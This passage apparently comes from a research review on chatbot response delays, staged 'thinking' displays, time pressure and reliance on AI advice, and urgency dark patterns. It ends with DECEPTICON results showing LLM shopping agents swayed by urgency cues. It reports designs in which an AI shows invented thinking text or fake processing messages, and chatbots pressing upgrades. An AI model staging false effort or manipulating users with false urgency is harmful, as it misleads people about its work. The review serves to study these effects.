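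People tolerate even less delay in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model generated the characters' replies, which began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking. When nothing filled the silence, all six ratings were worse at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5. People found the slowest characters less competent and more awkward to talk to, and were less willing to meet them again. When asked for their favourite character, 57% named one that had answered after 1.5 seconds, and 61% named one of the slowest as their least favourite.

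Maslych and colleagues also tested ways to fill the delay. In one version, the character touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see…". Participants then felt that it had responded sooner, with delays of both 4 and 6.5 seconds, but their other ratings did not reliably improve. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect on any rating. Yet 65% of participants ranked the human-like fillers first for future products, so people may like a filler that does little to improve their opinion of the speaker.

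A silence of 6.5 seconds is shorter than the nine-second wait that helped in typed chat. When people talk, they answer each other in well under a second on average, but they don't expect a considered written reply that quickly. This fits the idea that people judge a wait against what they expect, and it means no single pause suits every product.

### Explaining a wait and filling it

If expectations matter, a designer could change them by explaining why a reply took as long as it did. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) had ten people rate five kinds of explanation for a chatbot's response time, then tested the favourite in an online experiment with 194 participants. The chatbot replied either instantly or after a delay that depended on the length of the answer. The explanation made the chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy when the reply was instant, but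 had no effect when it was delayed.

Tan and colleagues credit this work with showing that a label such as "Analyzing your request…" during a pause increases trust, and they draw on that idea when recommending such labels. But the original abstract reports a benefit only for instant replies, so it does not support labelling a delay.

The Delft experiment does support the idea that if a quick answer looks shallow, a designer may be able to fix that by explaining why it was quick, rather than delaying it. The user then gets the answer sooner, and the explanation can be true. The experiment does not settle what happens when a company admits that it added a pause, because justifying a delay is different from admitting that it was unnecessary.

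Products more often fill a wait than explain it, and many now fill it with a few lines of "thinking". Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, about a recent situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a panel of thinking text for five seconds before the reply. In one group's panel, the chatbot promised empathy and support, and in the other's, it promised reliable, expert guidance. A third group saw no panel. GPT-4o wrote the thinking text when prompted for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions. A separate prompt, identical for all three groups, produced the advice, so the text was not a record of how the chatbot had reached its answer.

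The supportive text raised ratings of warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7, compared with no panel. The expert text raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. Ratings of competence did not differ reliably, and neither did people's desire to talk to the chatbot again. So a sentence or two of stated intentions had a clearer effect on how people saw the chatbot's character than on how capable they thought it was.

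It is hard to say how much of this came from waiting. The groups with a panel saw five seconds of text and animation, while the group without one saw neither, and Cox and colleagues describe no matching pause for that group. Some participants did mention the time, saying the chatbot seemed to be considering their situation carefully. But the words alone could explain most of the measured differences, since a promise of empathy is likely to sound warm even without a delay.

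The thinking text could also disappoint people. Several said it had led them to expect something more personal or strategic than the short suggestion that followed. One complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome". A pause without text may be less likely to disappoint in this way because it sets no specific expectation.

### What would settle the question

The main gap is the lack of an experiment in which people actually wait, in a modern chat window, for identical answers. Researchers could write the answers in advance and vary only the delay before they appear, from half a second to perhaps thirty seconds. Before each reply, they would ask participants how hard the question is for an AI and how long an answer should take.

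The competing explanations predict different results. If people equate time with effort and effort with quality, longer waits should raise ratings for all questions until people lose patience. If the effect depends on how hard a question seems, longer waits should raise ratings for questions that seem hard and lower them for those that seem easy. If people mainly dislike surprises, ratings should peak when the wait is close to what each person expected, whatever the question.

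Such a test needs far more participants than most of these studies had. Tan and colleagues had about 80 people at each wait and found a difference in thoughtfulness of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A study would need four groups of about 350, or roughly 1,400 people, to test whether the effect is 0.3 standard deviations larger for hard questions than for easy ones.

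Thinking displays need a separate experiment comparing four versions of the same reply: one with thinking text and a wait, one with only the text, one with only the wait, and one with neither. This would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the wait, which *Watching AI Think* could not do. Another group could read a plain statement that the designer had added the pause, to test whether any benefit remains when people know this.

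The experiment should also run for several weeks, because nearly all the chat studies measured a single session. In the forecasting studies, the penalty for slowness grew over just twelve predictions, but people who use a reasoning model every day may stop judging answers by how long they take.

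## Does more or less time change how far people follow AI advice?

Having more or less time can change how far people follow AI advice, but the direction of the effect depends on when the time is added or removed. In one small experiment, a ten-second pause after the advice appeared made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Pauses before the advice have had mixed results. On-screen timers have made people rely more on advice when they saw it before working out their own answer. Most of these experiments used puzzles or simulated advisers, so they are better evidence of how timing affects people than of how large the effect would be in a real product.

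### How researchers measure reliance

In a common design, a person gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 30, sees advice of 50 and settles on 40 has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. Reviewing earlier work in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, although about halfway would usually be reasonable if the adviser is well-meaning and independent.

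With multiple-choice questions, researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer. They need to count both overreliance (switching to a wrong answer) and underreliance (refusing to switch to a right one). A pause that made people reject all advice more often would reduce overreliance, but people would do worse when the AI was right.

### A pause before the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a 30-second wait as a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements with short explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

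In the "wait" version, the message "AI is processing the image" stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The researchers expected people to form their own hypothesis during the wait and then check the AI's explanation against it. They also tested two other forcing designs, one that made people click a button to see the suggestion and one that made them answer once before seeing it.

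When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose the same wrong ingredient to remove 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice at once. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions. For the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

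The forcing designs did not improve overall performance. People got 35% of complete answers right with immediate advice and 33% with the forcing designs. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 46% to about 41%. Buçinca and colleagues report no test of that difference, so it may be chance, but it would also be expected if forcing people to think made them reject some good advice along with the bad.

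These figures combine all three forcing designs, so they do not show what the wait did by itself. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, but each group was small, and a wait could easily have less effect than having to commit to an answer first. The benefits also went mainly to people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, so some people may not use a pause to think. Among those who enjoy it, overreliance when choosing the ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57%. The fall among other participants, from 50% to 37%, was not significant.

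The idea for the wait came from a 2019 paper by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, *A slow algorithm improves users' assessments of the algorithm's accuracy*. Buçinca and colleagues cite it as evidence that simply delaying a recommendation can improve outcomes. The title refers to an improvement in how well people judge the algorithm's accuracy. Better judgment should help them decide when to follow the algorithm, but someone can know that an adviser is often wrong and still accept its answer to a hard question.

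Another experiment suggests that a wait can make people more willing to take advice. In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) gave 116 students tasks that called for either quick intuition or slow reasoning, with incentives for performance. The AI's advice arrived after either a short or a long delay. On both kinds of task, students showed less *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it would help, when the delay was longer. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Efendić and colleagues, whose participants rated an algorithm's slow forecasts as less accurate. The experiment also does not show that the students' decisions improved, because following an algorithm more closely helps only when its advice is better than one's own judgement.

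These mixed results would make sense if a wait both gives people time to think and makes the AI seem to be working hard.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, came close to testing the appearance of effort by itself. Participants answered 30 two-option, school-level science questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw the AI's choice and its stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. Whenever a person's trust was below 5, one version of the program showed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before revealing the advice, though it did no extra computation.

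The researchers hoped the message would make distrustful people more willing to accept good advice. It did little to reduce inappropriate reliance (overreliance plus underreliance) and did not improve accuracy.

This may be because participants had already chosen an answer before the message appeared, so the wait gave them little reason to form an independent opinion. The message could then influence them only by making the AI seem to put in effort, and that was unlikely to outweigh having just seen how often the AI was wrong. The message might work better on people who get no feedback on the AI's accuracy, as is normal when someone asks a chatbot for advice.

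### A pause after the advice

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a delay when a person's trust was above 8. The program showed the advice, asked the person to consider it carefully and blocked the final decision for ten seconds. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

It is sensible to intervene when people's trust is high. In a separate part of the research, doctors using a simulated diagnostic assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. A pause after the advice appears gives people time to check it against what they already know, whereas people who wait before the advice have nothing to check yet.

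The experiment did not compare pauses before and after advice under equal conditions, so it does not establish that pauses work after advice and fail before it. Distrustful people got a pause before the advice with a claim that the AI was thinking, while trusting people got a pause after the advice with a request to think carefully. The request alone might have produced some of the benefit.

The evidence is also thin because only some questions can reveal overreliance. Each version had about 30 participants, who answered 900 questions between them. The AI was wrong on about 29% of these, and people working alone chose correctly about 67% of the time:

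900 × 0.29 × 0.67 ≈ 175 cases

In roughly 175 cases, then, a person would start with the right answer and get wrong advice. Only cases with trust above 8 could show the effect of the pause, and several of these could come from the same person.

It would also be hard to decide when a real product should pause. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's past interactions, and none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. Pausing after every answer would avoid that problem, but people might stop using the time. In the same research, explanations of why the AI might be wrong helped less when shown every time than when shown only at moments of high trust.

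### When reasoning fills the wait

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, separated the effect of showing reasoning text during a wait from the effect of the wait itself. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and earned money for correct decisions. For the first 20 candidates, they saw scores for education and experience, the same information the AI had. For the next 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

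Participants made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. One group saw a short paragraph of reasoning before the recommendation, and another saw a longer version with three arguments. A third group saw only a spinner labelled "AI is thinking", which ran for as long as the short paragraph took to appear. Waiting time therefore cannot explain the difference between the spinner and short-paragraph groups.

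| Outcome | Spinner only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

When people had information the AI lacked, seeing its reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by about four percentage points. The long version of the reasoning took longer to appear but produced no more agreement than the short one. This suggests that seeing a plausible argument mattered more than its length or the extra seconds spent reading it.

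Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning text made people overtrust the AI and neglect their own information. Agreement clearly rose, but the loss of accuracy is less certain. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when both sides had the same information, so some of the smaller gain could reflect a higher starting accuracy rather than a lower final one.

The text was also more one-sided than a model's raw reasoning. The researchers took reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a model shorten it. They instructed the model to give three reasons supporting the final decision in the long version, and to avoid any conclusion that sounded uncertain in the short version. Reasoning that kept its doubts and false starts might persuade people less. Still, many commercial assistants show polished summaries, so the experiment resembles what their users see.

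### Why a deadline changes decisions

Time pressure can change both how carefully people decide and the strategy they use. In experiments published in 1988, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose among gambles with different prizes and probabilities. Under moderate time pressure, people mostly worked faster and focused on the most important information. Under severe pressure, they also switched from evaluating each option as a whole to comparing the options on one important feature at a time.

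Relying on AI advice under time pressure can be sensible. Payne and colleagues used computer simulations to show that when time is short, a simple rule that a person can finish applying may beat a thorough method that the deadline cuts off. Accepting whatever the AI recommends is a very simple rule. It may work well if the AI is usually right, but it offers no protection when the AI is wrong.

Psychologists use the *drift-diffusion model* to study quick choices between two options, and it describes more precisely how haste can reduce accuracy. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and drifts towards the correct answer, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold on either side. A higher threshold means more caution, and a deadline can lead people to lower it.

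If the total starts halfway between the two thresholds:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × drift × threshold ÷ noise²))

mean decision time = (threshold ÷ drift) × tanh(drift × threshold ÷ noise²)

Here e is about 2.718, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose the drift is 0.5 and the noise is 1. With a threshold of 2, accuracy is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, and the mean decision time is 4 × tanh(1), or 3.0 units. Halving the threshold to 1 reduces the mean decision time by about 70%, to 0.9 units, and accuracy by 15 percentage points, to 73%.

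Advice can enter this model as a head start. Suppose that seeing the AI's answer first moves the starting point 0.5 towards that answer. This figure is invented, but it shows how haste and advice interact. With noise of 1, the chance of a correct answer is:

(1 − e^(−2 × drift × (threshold + start))) ÷ (1 − e^(−4 × drift × threshold))

The start is +0.5 when the advice is right and −0.5 when it is wrong.

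| Advice seen first | Accuracy with a threshold of 2 | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 73% |
| Correct | 94% | 90% |
| Wrong | 79% | 46% |

Wrong advice lowers a cautious person's accuracy by 9 points and a hurried person's by 27. The advice gives both people the same head start, but it covers half the distance to the hurried person's threshold, compared with a quarter for the cautious person, so the hurried person often stops before contrary evidence can overcome it. Haste does little harm when the advice is correct, which may be why people don't notice the risk.

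### Countdowns and AI advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested time pressure with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted a response as overreliance if it matched an inferior or wrong recommendation from the AI.

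In the main experiment, 316 people each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one recommending at most 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle clock turned orange and then red, but nothing happened when it reached zero, and people could keep working on the puzzle for as long as they liked. The other half had the same 20 minutes but no clocks. The pressure therefore came almost entirely from the display, so the experiment is close to a matched-content test of an urgency cue.

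| Type of help | Overreliance: no clocks → clocks | Accuracy: no clocks → clocks | Seconds per puzzle: no clocks → clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.41 → 0.59 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |

When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the clocks significantly raised overreliance, from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008). When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal. This fits the head-start account, since people who had already worked through the puzzle had their own answer to compare with the AI's.

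The clocks made people with AI help work faster, but their overall accuracy barely fell. Those who saw the advice with each puzzle sped up enough to finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16. Following the AI was a reasonable way to save time in this game, where a mistake had minor consequences and there were more puzzles to solve. The same habit would be much more worrying in a single decision about a loan or a medical treatment.

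An earlier experiment by the same team had less clear results. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle was 51% without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with clocks kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, which would have made the two conditions look more alike. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a countdown could affect decisions people make after it disappears.

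Some people also relied on the AI much more than others, and tended to do so throughout the session. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the people who overrelied the most got 55% right when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. People who overrelied less did about equally well either way, and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. This supports requiring an answer first only from people who tend to overrely, although the researchers did not test a system that did so.

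### Pathologists against the clock

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with predictions from a working AI model. In each round, they assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, describes the countdown. A bar shrank and turned from mint to a reddish colour, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed. Participants could still submit an estimate after the time ran out. Unlike the alien puzzles, this task put pressure on people and also took information away from them.

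The researchers measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 (ignoring the AI) and 1 (adopting its estimate). Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). If a pathologist's first estimate was 30% and the AI's was 50%, these weights would put the final estimate at 39.6% without the countdown and 40.8% with it.

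Greater reliance under time pressure may have been partly justified. The pathologists' unaided estimates were off by an average of 15.3 percentage points with the countdown and 13.6 without it, and it makes sense to give an adviser more weight when one's own judgement is less accurate. With the AI's help, their average error under time pressure fell to 12.2 points.

Any harm from the countdown came from a small number of cases. Rosbach and colleagues counted decisions where a pathologist had first placed an image on the correct side of a 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 decisions (about 7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers did not test this difference, and a few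 extreme estimates could account for much of it.

### Why the order of events matters

The effects of time pressure are less contradictory if we consider what a person had in mind before the pressure began. People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they meet, which is called *anchoring*. They adjust away from this anchor as they think, so a shortage of time can leave them close to it.

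If people see the AI's answer first, haste should increase their reliance on it. This happened in the main alien experiment, and probably with the pathologists too, because two weeks had passed since their own estimates. If people answer first, their own answer can become the anchor, and haste could make them stick to it. A study by Cao and colleagues, as described by Swaroop and colleagues, fits this prediction. People gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI. Giving them less time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

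Extra time should make people follow AI advice less. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time anchored less on the AI's answer and made decisions closer to their own knowledge. On this account, the ten-second pause after advice helped because it gave people who trusted the AI time to move away from its answer.

Anchoring does not explain all of these results. In the alien puzzles, the clocks slightly raised overreliance even when people answered first. Rosbach and colleagues also mention other research in which time pressure reduced dependence on automation. In their earlier paper, the pathologists were generally more likely to follow a wrong prediction when it resembled their own mistaken estimate, but the countdown seemed to weaken this tendency while increasing reliance overall.

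### A warning from research on cooperation

A convincing effect of time pressure can disappear, as it did in research on cooperation. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more to a shared pot of money when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. The result suggested that people are generous by instinct and become selfish when they reflect.

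In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the key experiment using a plan registered in advance. Across everyone assigned to each group, contributions were 0.37 percentage points lower under time pressure, practically no difference. When the laboratories counted only people who had kept to the time limits, as the original analysis did, hurried people contributed 10.37 points more.

The gap arose because 65.9% of the people in the hurried group took longer than ten seconds. Removing them left only unusually fast deciders, who may already have differed from everyone else. The apparent effect of haste could therefore come from who remained in the analysis.

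The AI experiments mostly avoid this mistake. Swaroop and colleagues did not exclude people for running past the 60-second clock, but did exclude 12 for answering too quickly or taking far longer on one puzzle than on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues accepted late estimates. The cooperation research is also a reason not to rely too heavily on a single positive result. The evidence on whether clocks increase overreliance on AI advice includes one clear result, one inconclusive experiment by the same team and a small shift among 28 specialists.

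### An experiment to separate thinking from persuasion

A better test of added time would give everyone the same advice with no pause, a ten-second pause before it or a ten-second pause after it. Half of the participants would answer each question before seeing the advice. During the pause, participants would see either a message that the AI was thinking or a label saying that the designer had added the pause. The researchers would measure separately how often people followed right advice and wrong advice.

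If a pause helps people think, they should follow wrong advice less often and right advice almost as often as they would without the pause, even when they see the honest label. If the pause persuades by suggesting that the AI is putting in effort, people should follow both kinds of advice more often, but mainly when they see the message about thinking. If the pause only makes people stubborn, they should follow both kinds less often.

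Researchers could vary whether people see a clock separately from how much time they have. Some people would see a clock but have plenty of time, while others would have little time and no clock, only a warning beforehand. This would show whether a countdown works by taking away time or by making people feel that they have less of it. The main analysis should include everyone, even those who miss the deadline.

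The number of wrong-advice cases would matter more than the total number of questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level, a comparison of two groups needs:

cases per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

That is more than twice the roughly 175 cases that each version of the ten-second pause experiment could provide, even before restricting them to moments of high trust. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but each person would contribute several, so the real experiment would have to be even larger.

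## Do countdowns and urgent wording change choices?

Countdowns and low-stock messages can change what people buy, but the effects seem to be small, and at least one large experiment found none. Almost all of this evidence comes from shop pages, and very little comes from chatbots that tell people to hurry. AI agents that shop for a user may be easier to sway. In one large set of test tasks, urgency cues worked on agents two to four times as often as on people, although a smaller study found no effect on agents.

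### Three ways a deadline could work

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Troubling Online Shopping Habits* describes a "scarcity" bias that makes an offer look more valuable because it seems rare. Inferring value from rarity is often reasonable, since popular things do sell out.

A deadline also gives the shopper something to lose. People generally feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so a discount that ends tonight can be harder to pass up than one with no end date, even if the deadline doesn't improve the shopper's opinion of the product.

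The remaining possibility is that the deadline leaves too little time to compare products or prices, in which case haste would have the effects shown in the research on AI advice. That could happen with 60 seconds left on the clock, but not with eleven hours.

A false deadline can mislead even a calm shopper who weighs the options carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that headphones cost $80 in a sale and $100 otherwise. A shopper thinks there is a 30% chance of finding them elsewhere for $70, and would otherwise come back and buy them here. The expected price of looking around first is:

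if the sale continues: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = $77

if the sale ends meanwhile: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = $91

Looking around saves $3 on average if the sale continues, but costs $11 if it ends. Someone who believes a false deadline will therefore reasonably buy at once and pay more than necessary. Something similar could have happened with Samsung's "limited time only" vacuum cleaner. According to Deceptive Design's *Urgency*, the discount grew by $100 during the two-month offer, so anyone who rushed to buy at the start paid $100 more than someone who waited.

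### How common the cues are in online shops

Arunesh Mathur and colleagues published the best-known count of dark patterns in 2019. They used a crawler, a program that browses websites automatically, to visit about 11,000 shopping sites. *GUI vs CUI* (Balliu, 2026), a thesis from the Technical University of Vienna, reports that they found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11% of the sites visited. Mathur's team counted 393 countdown timers and 632 low-stock messages among them. Quartz reported that in more than 100 cases the timer restarted or the offer continued after its deadline. The team also found 22 outside companies that sold ready-made dark patterns.

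In January 2023, the European Commission published the results of a check of 399 online shops by national consumer authorities. They found fake countdown timers on 42 of them, or about 11%. Mathur's team had found misleading deadlines on about 1% of sites. These two rates can't be used to measure growth in the practice, because the authorities chose which shops to check and inspected them by hand.

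Broader counts of dark patterns are less informative about urgency. A 2022 Commission study reported at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. Balliu lists the most common as hidden information, preselected options, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration, none of which is an urgency cue.

A cue's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz suggested that dark patterns spread because companies' private tests had shown them to be profitable. That may be true of large retailers, but a small shop can install a ready-made timer in minutes and never test it.

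### What the experiments found

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran two experiments in which Americans decided whether to accept a data-protection plan. In the first, mild dark patterns, none of which used urgency, raised acceptance from 11.3% to 25.4%. The second experiment, outlined in Strahilevitz (2022), added urgency. Each of 3,777 people saw between zero and three dark patterns, and the price after a free month varied from $8.99 to $38.99 a month. The published article reports that "must act now" messages did not make people more likely to accept, while hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked much better.

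This null result rules out a large effect but not a small one. There were five versions of the offer's wording, so if the groups were equal in size, about 755 people saw each. With acceptance of 11.3% in the comparison group, the smallest difference that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting was roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.113 × 0.887 ÷ 755) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The study could easily have missed a rise from 11% to 13%, which many sellers would value. The message may also have been less persuasive because the product was a digital service, which cannot run out.

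In *The Time is Ticking*, Tiemessen and colleagues (2023) sent 245 people through a simulated online shop with no special offer, a discount, or a discount with a false countdown, which had no effect on the deal. Both kinds of discount increased preference for the discounted product, but the published summary reports no extra gain from the timer. With about 82 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between the two discount groups, around 22 percentage points if half of the people with a plain discount chose the product. Participants called the false timers manipulative and unethical.

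*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages did meaningfully increase purchases, especially among older consumers. A 2022 review by Barton and colleagues combined 416 results from 131 studies of scarcity marketing. It found that the effect on people's intention to buy varied with the conditions and the type of product, according to New Neuromarketing's *Mastering Scarcity*.

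In *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) combined earlier results with new experiments and concluded that the gains from limited-time offers in physical shops may not appear online. One reason they give is that online time limits seem to trigger more *persuasion knowledge*, people's awareness that someone is trying to influence them. Lamberton offered a simpler reason in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*. Someone who dislikes an offer in a shop has to drive somewhere else, while an online shopper can look elsewhere with almost no effort.

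In a survey of 406 people that Balliu describes, 84% recognised high-demand and limited-time messages as attempts to influence them, compared with fewer than half for preselected options. But even those who spotted a dark pattern said that such designs influenced them.

The largest body of field evidence comes from Qubit, which sold software for testing and personalising websites and so had a commercial interest in the results. In 2017 it pooled about 6,700 experiments on retailers' live sites and estimated that urgency messages such as countdowns raised revenue per visitor by about 1.5%, and low-stock messages by about 2.9%. These figures do not separate true deadlines from false ones or show how many buyers later regretted their purchase.

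### Why the results differ

Statistical power probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that 3% of a shop's visitors buy something, and that a countdown raises this by 1.5% of its value, to 3.045%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a retailer would need:

visitors per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.00045² ≈ 2.3 million

No laboratory study is nearly as large. In an experiment with a few hundred people, an effect of this size would be indistinguishable from no effect, but it would still earn a large retailer a lot of money.

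The outcome a study measures also matters, because preferring a product in a simulated shop costs participants nothing. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a fictitious trading platform that asked people to pay for a financial product immediately. The study tested shaming language, visually dominant buttons and obstacles to leaving, but not urgency. Uptake fell noticeably once people had to enter payment details. If urgency works the same way, experiments that end with a click will overstate sales on sites that require a card number. They may better predict sales on sites that already store one, and an assistant with permission to pay would remove the need to enter payment details.

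On a first visit, shoppers cannot tell whether a deadline is real, so its effect depends on whether they believe it. Someone who returns the next day and finds the same sale can learn to ignore the countdown, so familiarity should weaken the effect of false deadlines more than that of real ones. A higher price could weaken the effect by giving people more reason to compare options, or strengthen it by giving them a larger discount to lose. None of these experiments separated price, familiarity and the truth of the deadline well enough to show how much each one matters.

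### When a chatbot says to hurry

There is little direct evidence on urgent wording in conversation. The closest experiments tested other tactics, and they suggest that results from shop pages won't apply directly to conversation.

Balliu compared the same manipulations on web pages and in chats. Each of the 22 participants rated 16 static mock-ups, which covered four tactics in both formats, with a neutral version of each. The tactics, none of which involved a deadline, were obstructing a cancellation, shaming people for declining, forcing them to hand over data, and hiding costs.

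The effect of the chat format depended on the tactic. People trusted the service less when a chatbot obstructed them or hid information than when a web page did, and several found the obstruction rude. The format made no difference for shaming. Among people who described the forced data collection scenario, only 25% identified the tactic in the chat, compared with 74% on the web page. Several praised the chatbot's string of questions as good service.

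A chatbot that repeats "only two left" may seem as pushy as one that blocks a cancellation. But a single remark that the price goes up tonight could pass for helpful advice, since an assistant would often be right to mention a real deadline. Shoppers have learned to distrust countdown clocks on sales pages, but may be less wary of an urgent sentence within an answer to their question.

Conversation can change behaviour. In an online experiment by Adam and Benlian that Balliu summarises, 4% of people gave their email address when an ordinary form asked for it. The share was 11% when the site asked its questions one turn at a time, and 32% when it also offered information before asking for any. The researchers attribute this to social habits such as returning a favour. A request to decide quickly might draw on similar habits, but the experiment did not test such a request.

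Complaints so far show little sign of the problem. Traubinger and colleagues collected 69 complaints about chatbots from Reddit, a dark-pattern website and a US consumer agency. They found nagging, shaming, forced action, obstruction and difficult cancellation, but no false urgency. However, the collection is small and, like the incident databases, includes only what people noticed. Claims of urgency could be even harder to check when a voice assistant makes them, because listeners cannot skim or scroll back.

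The closest thing to urgency that Joshi and colleagues document in a current chatbot is a usage limit. ChatGPT counts down the messages left with its better model and asks the user to "upgrade to a Business plan to keep the conversation going", which Joshi and colleagues consider pushy. Replika shows a persistent banner that reads "Unlock Replika Pro".

Unlike a fake countdown, a message count reflects a real limit, since the better model does become unavailable. It also lets a user with five messages left save them for the hardest questions. But the company sets the limit and sells access beyond it, and the upgrade prompt appears when stopping is most inconvenient. Showing the count earlier, without the sales pitch, would give people the same information with less pressure. Joshi and colleagues recommend disclosing the limits of each price tier upfront.

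Joshi and colleagues also describe a harsher tactic, used in video games, of making people pay to keep something they already have. A chatbot could threaten to delete saved memories or past conversations unless the user upgraded. The researchers had not seen any chatbot do this.

### AI agents as shoppers

An AI agent carries out a task step by step, for example by opening a shop's website, choosing a product and paying. A seller's message can sway the agent if the model treats it as evidence about the product, even though a countdown cannot make the agent anxious.

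In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested this with 600 tasks on purpose-built websites. Eighty of the tasks contained an urgency cue, a category that included scarcity messages. They counted a cue as successful when it produced its intended outcome, whether or not the agent also completed the task. The 200 human participants did the same kinds of tasks without knowing about the dark patterns.

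| Shopper | Urgency cues that worked | All dark patterns that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 78.5% |
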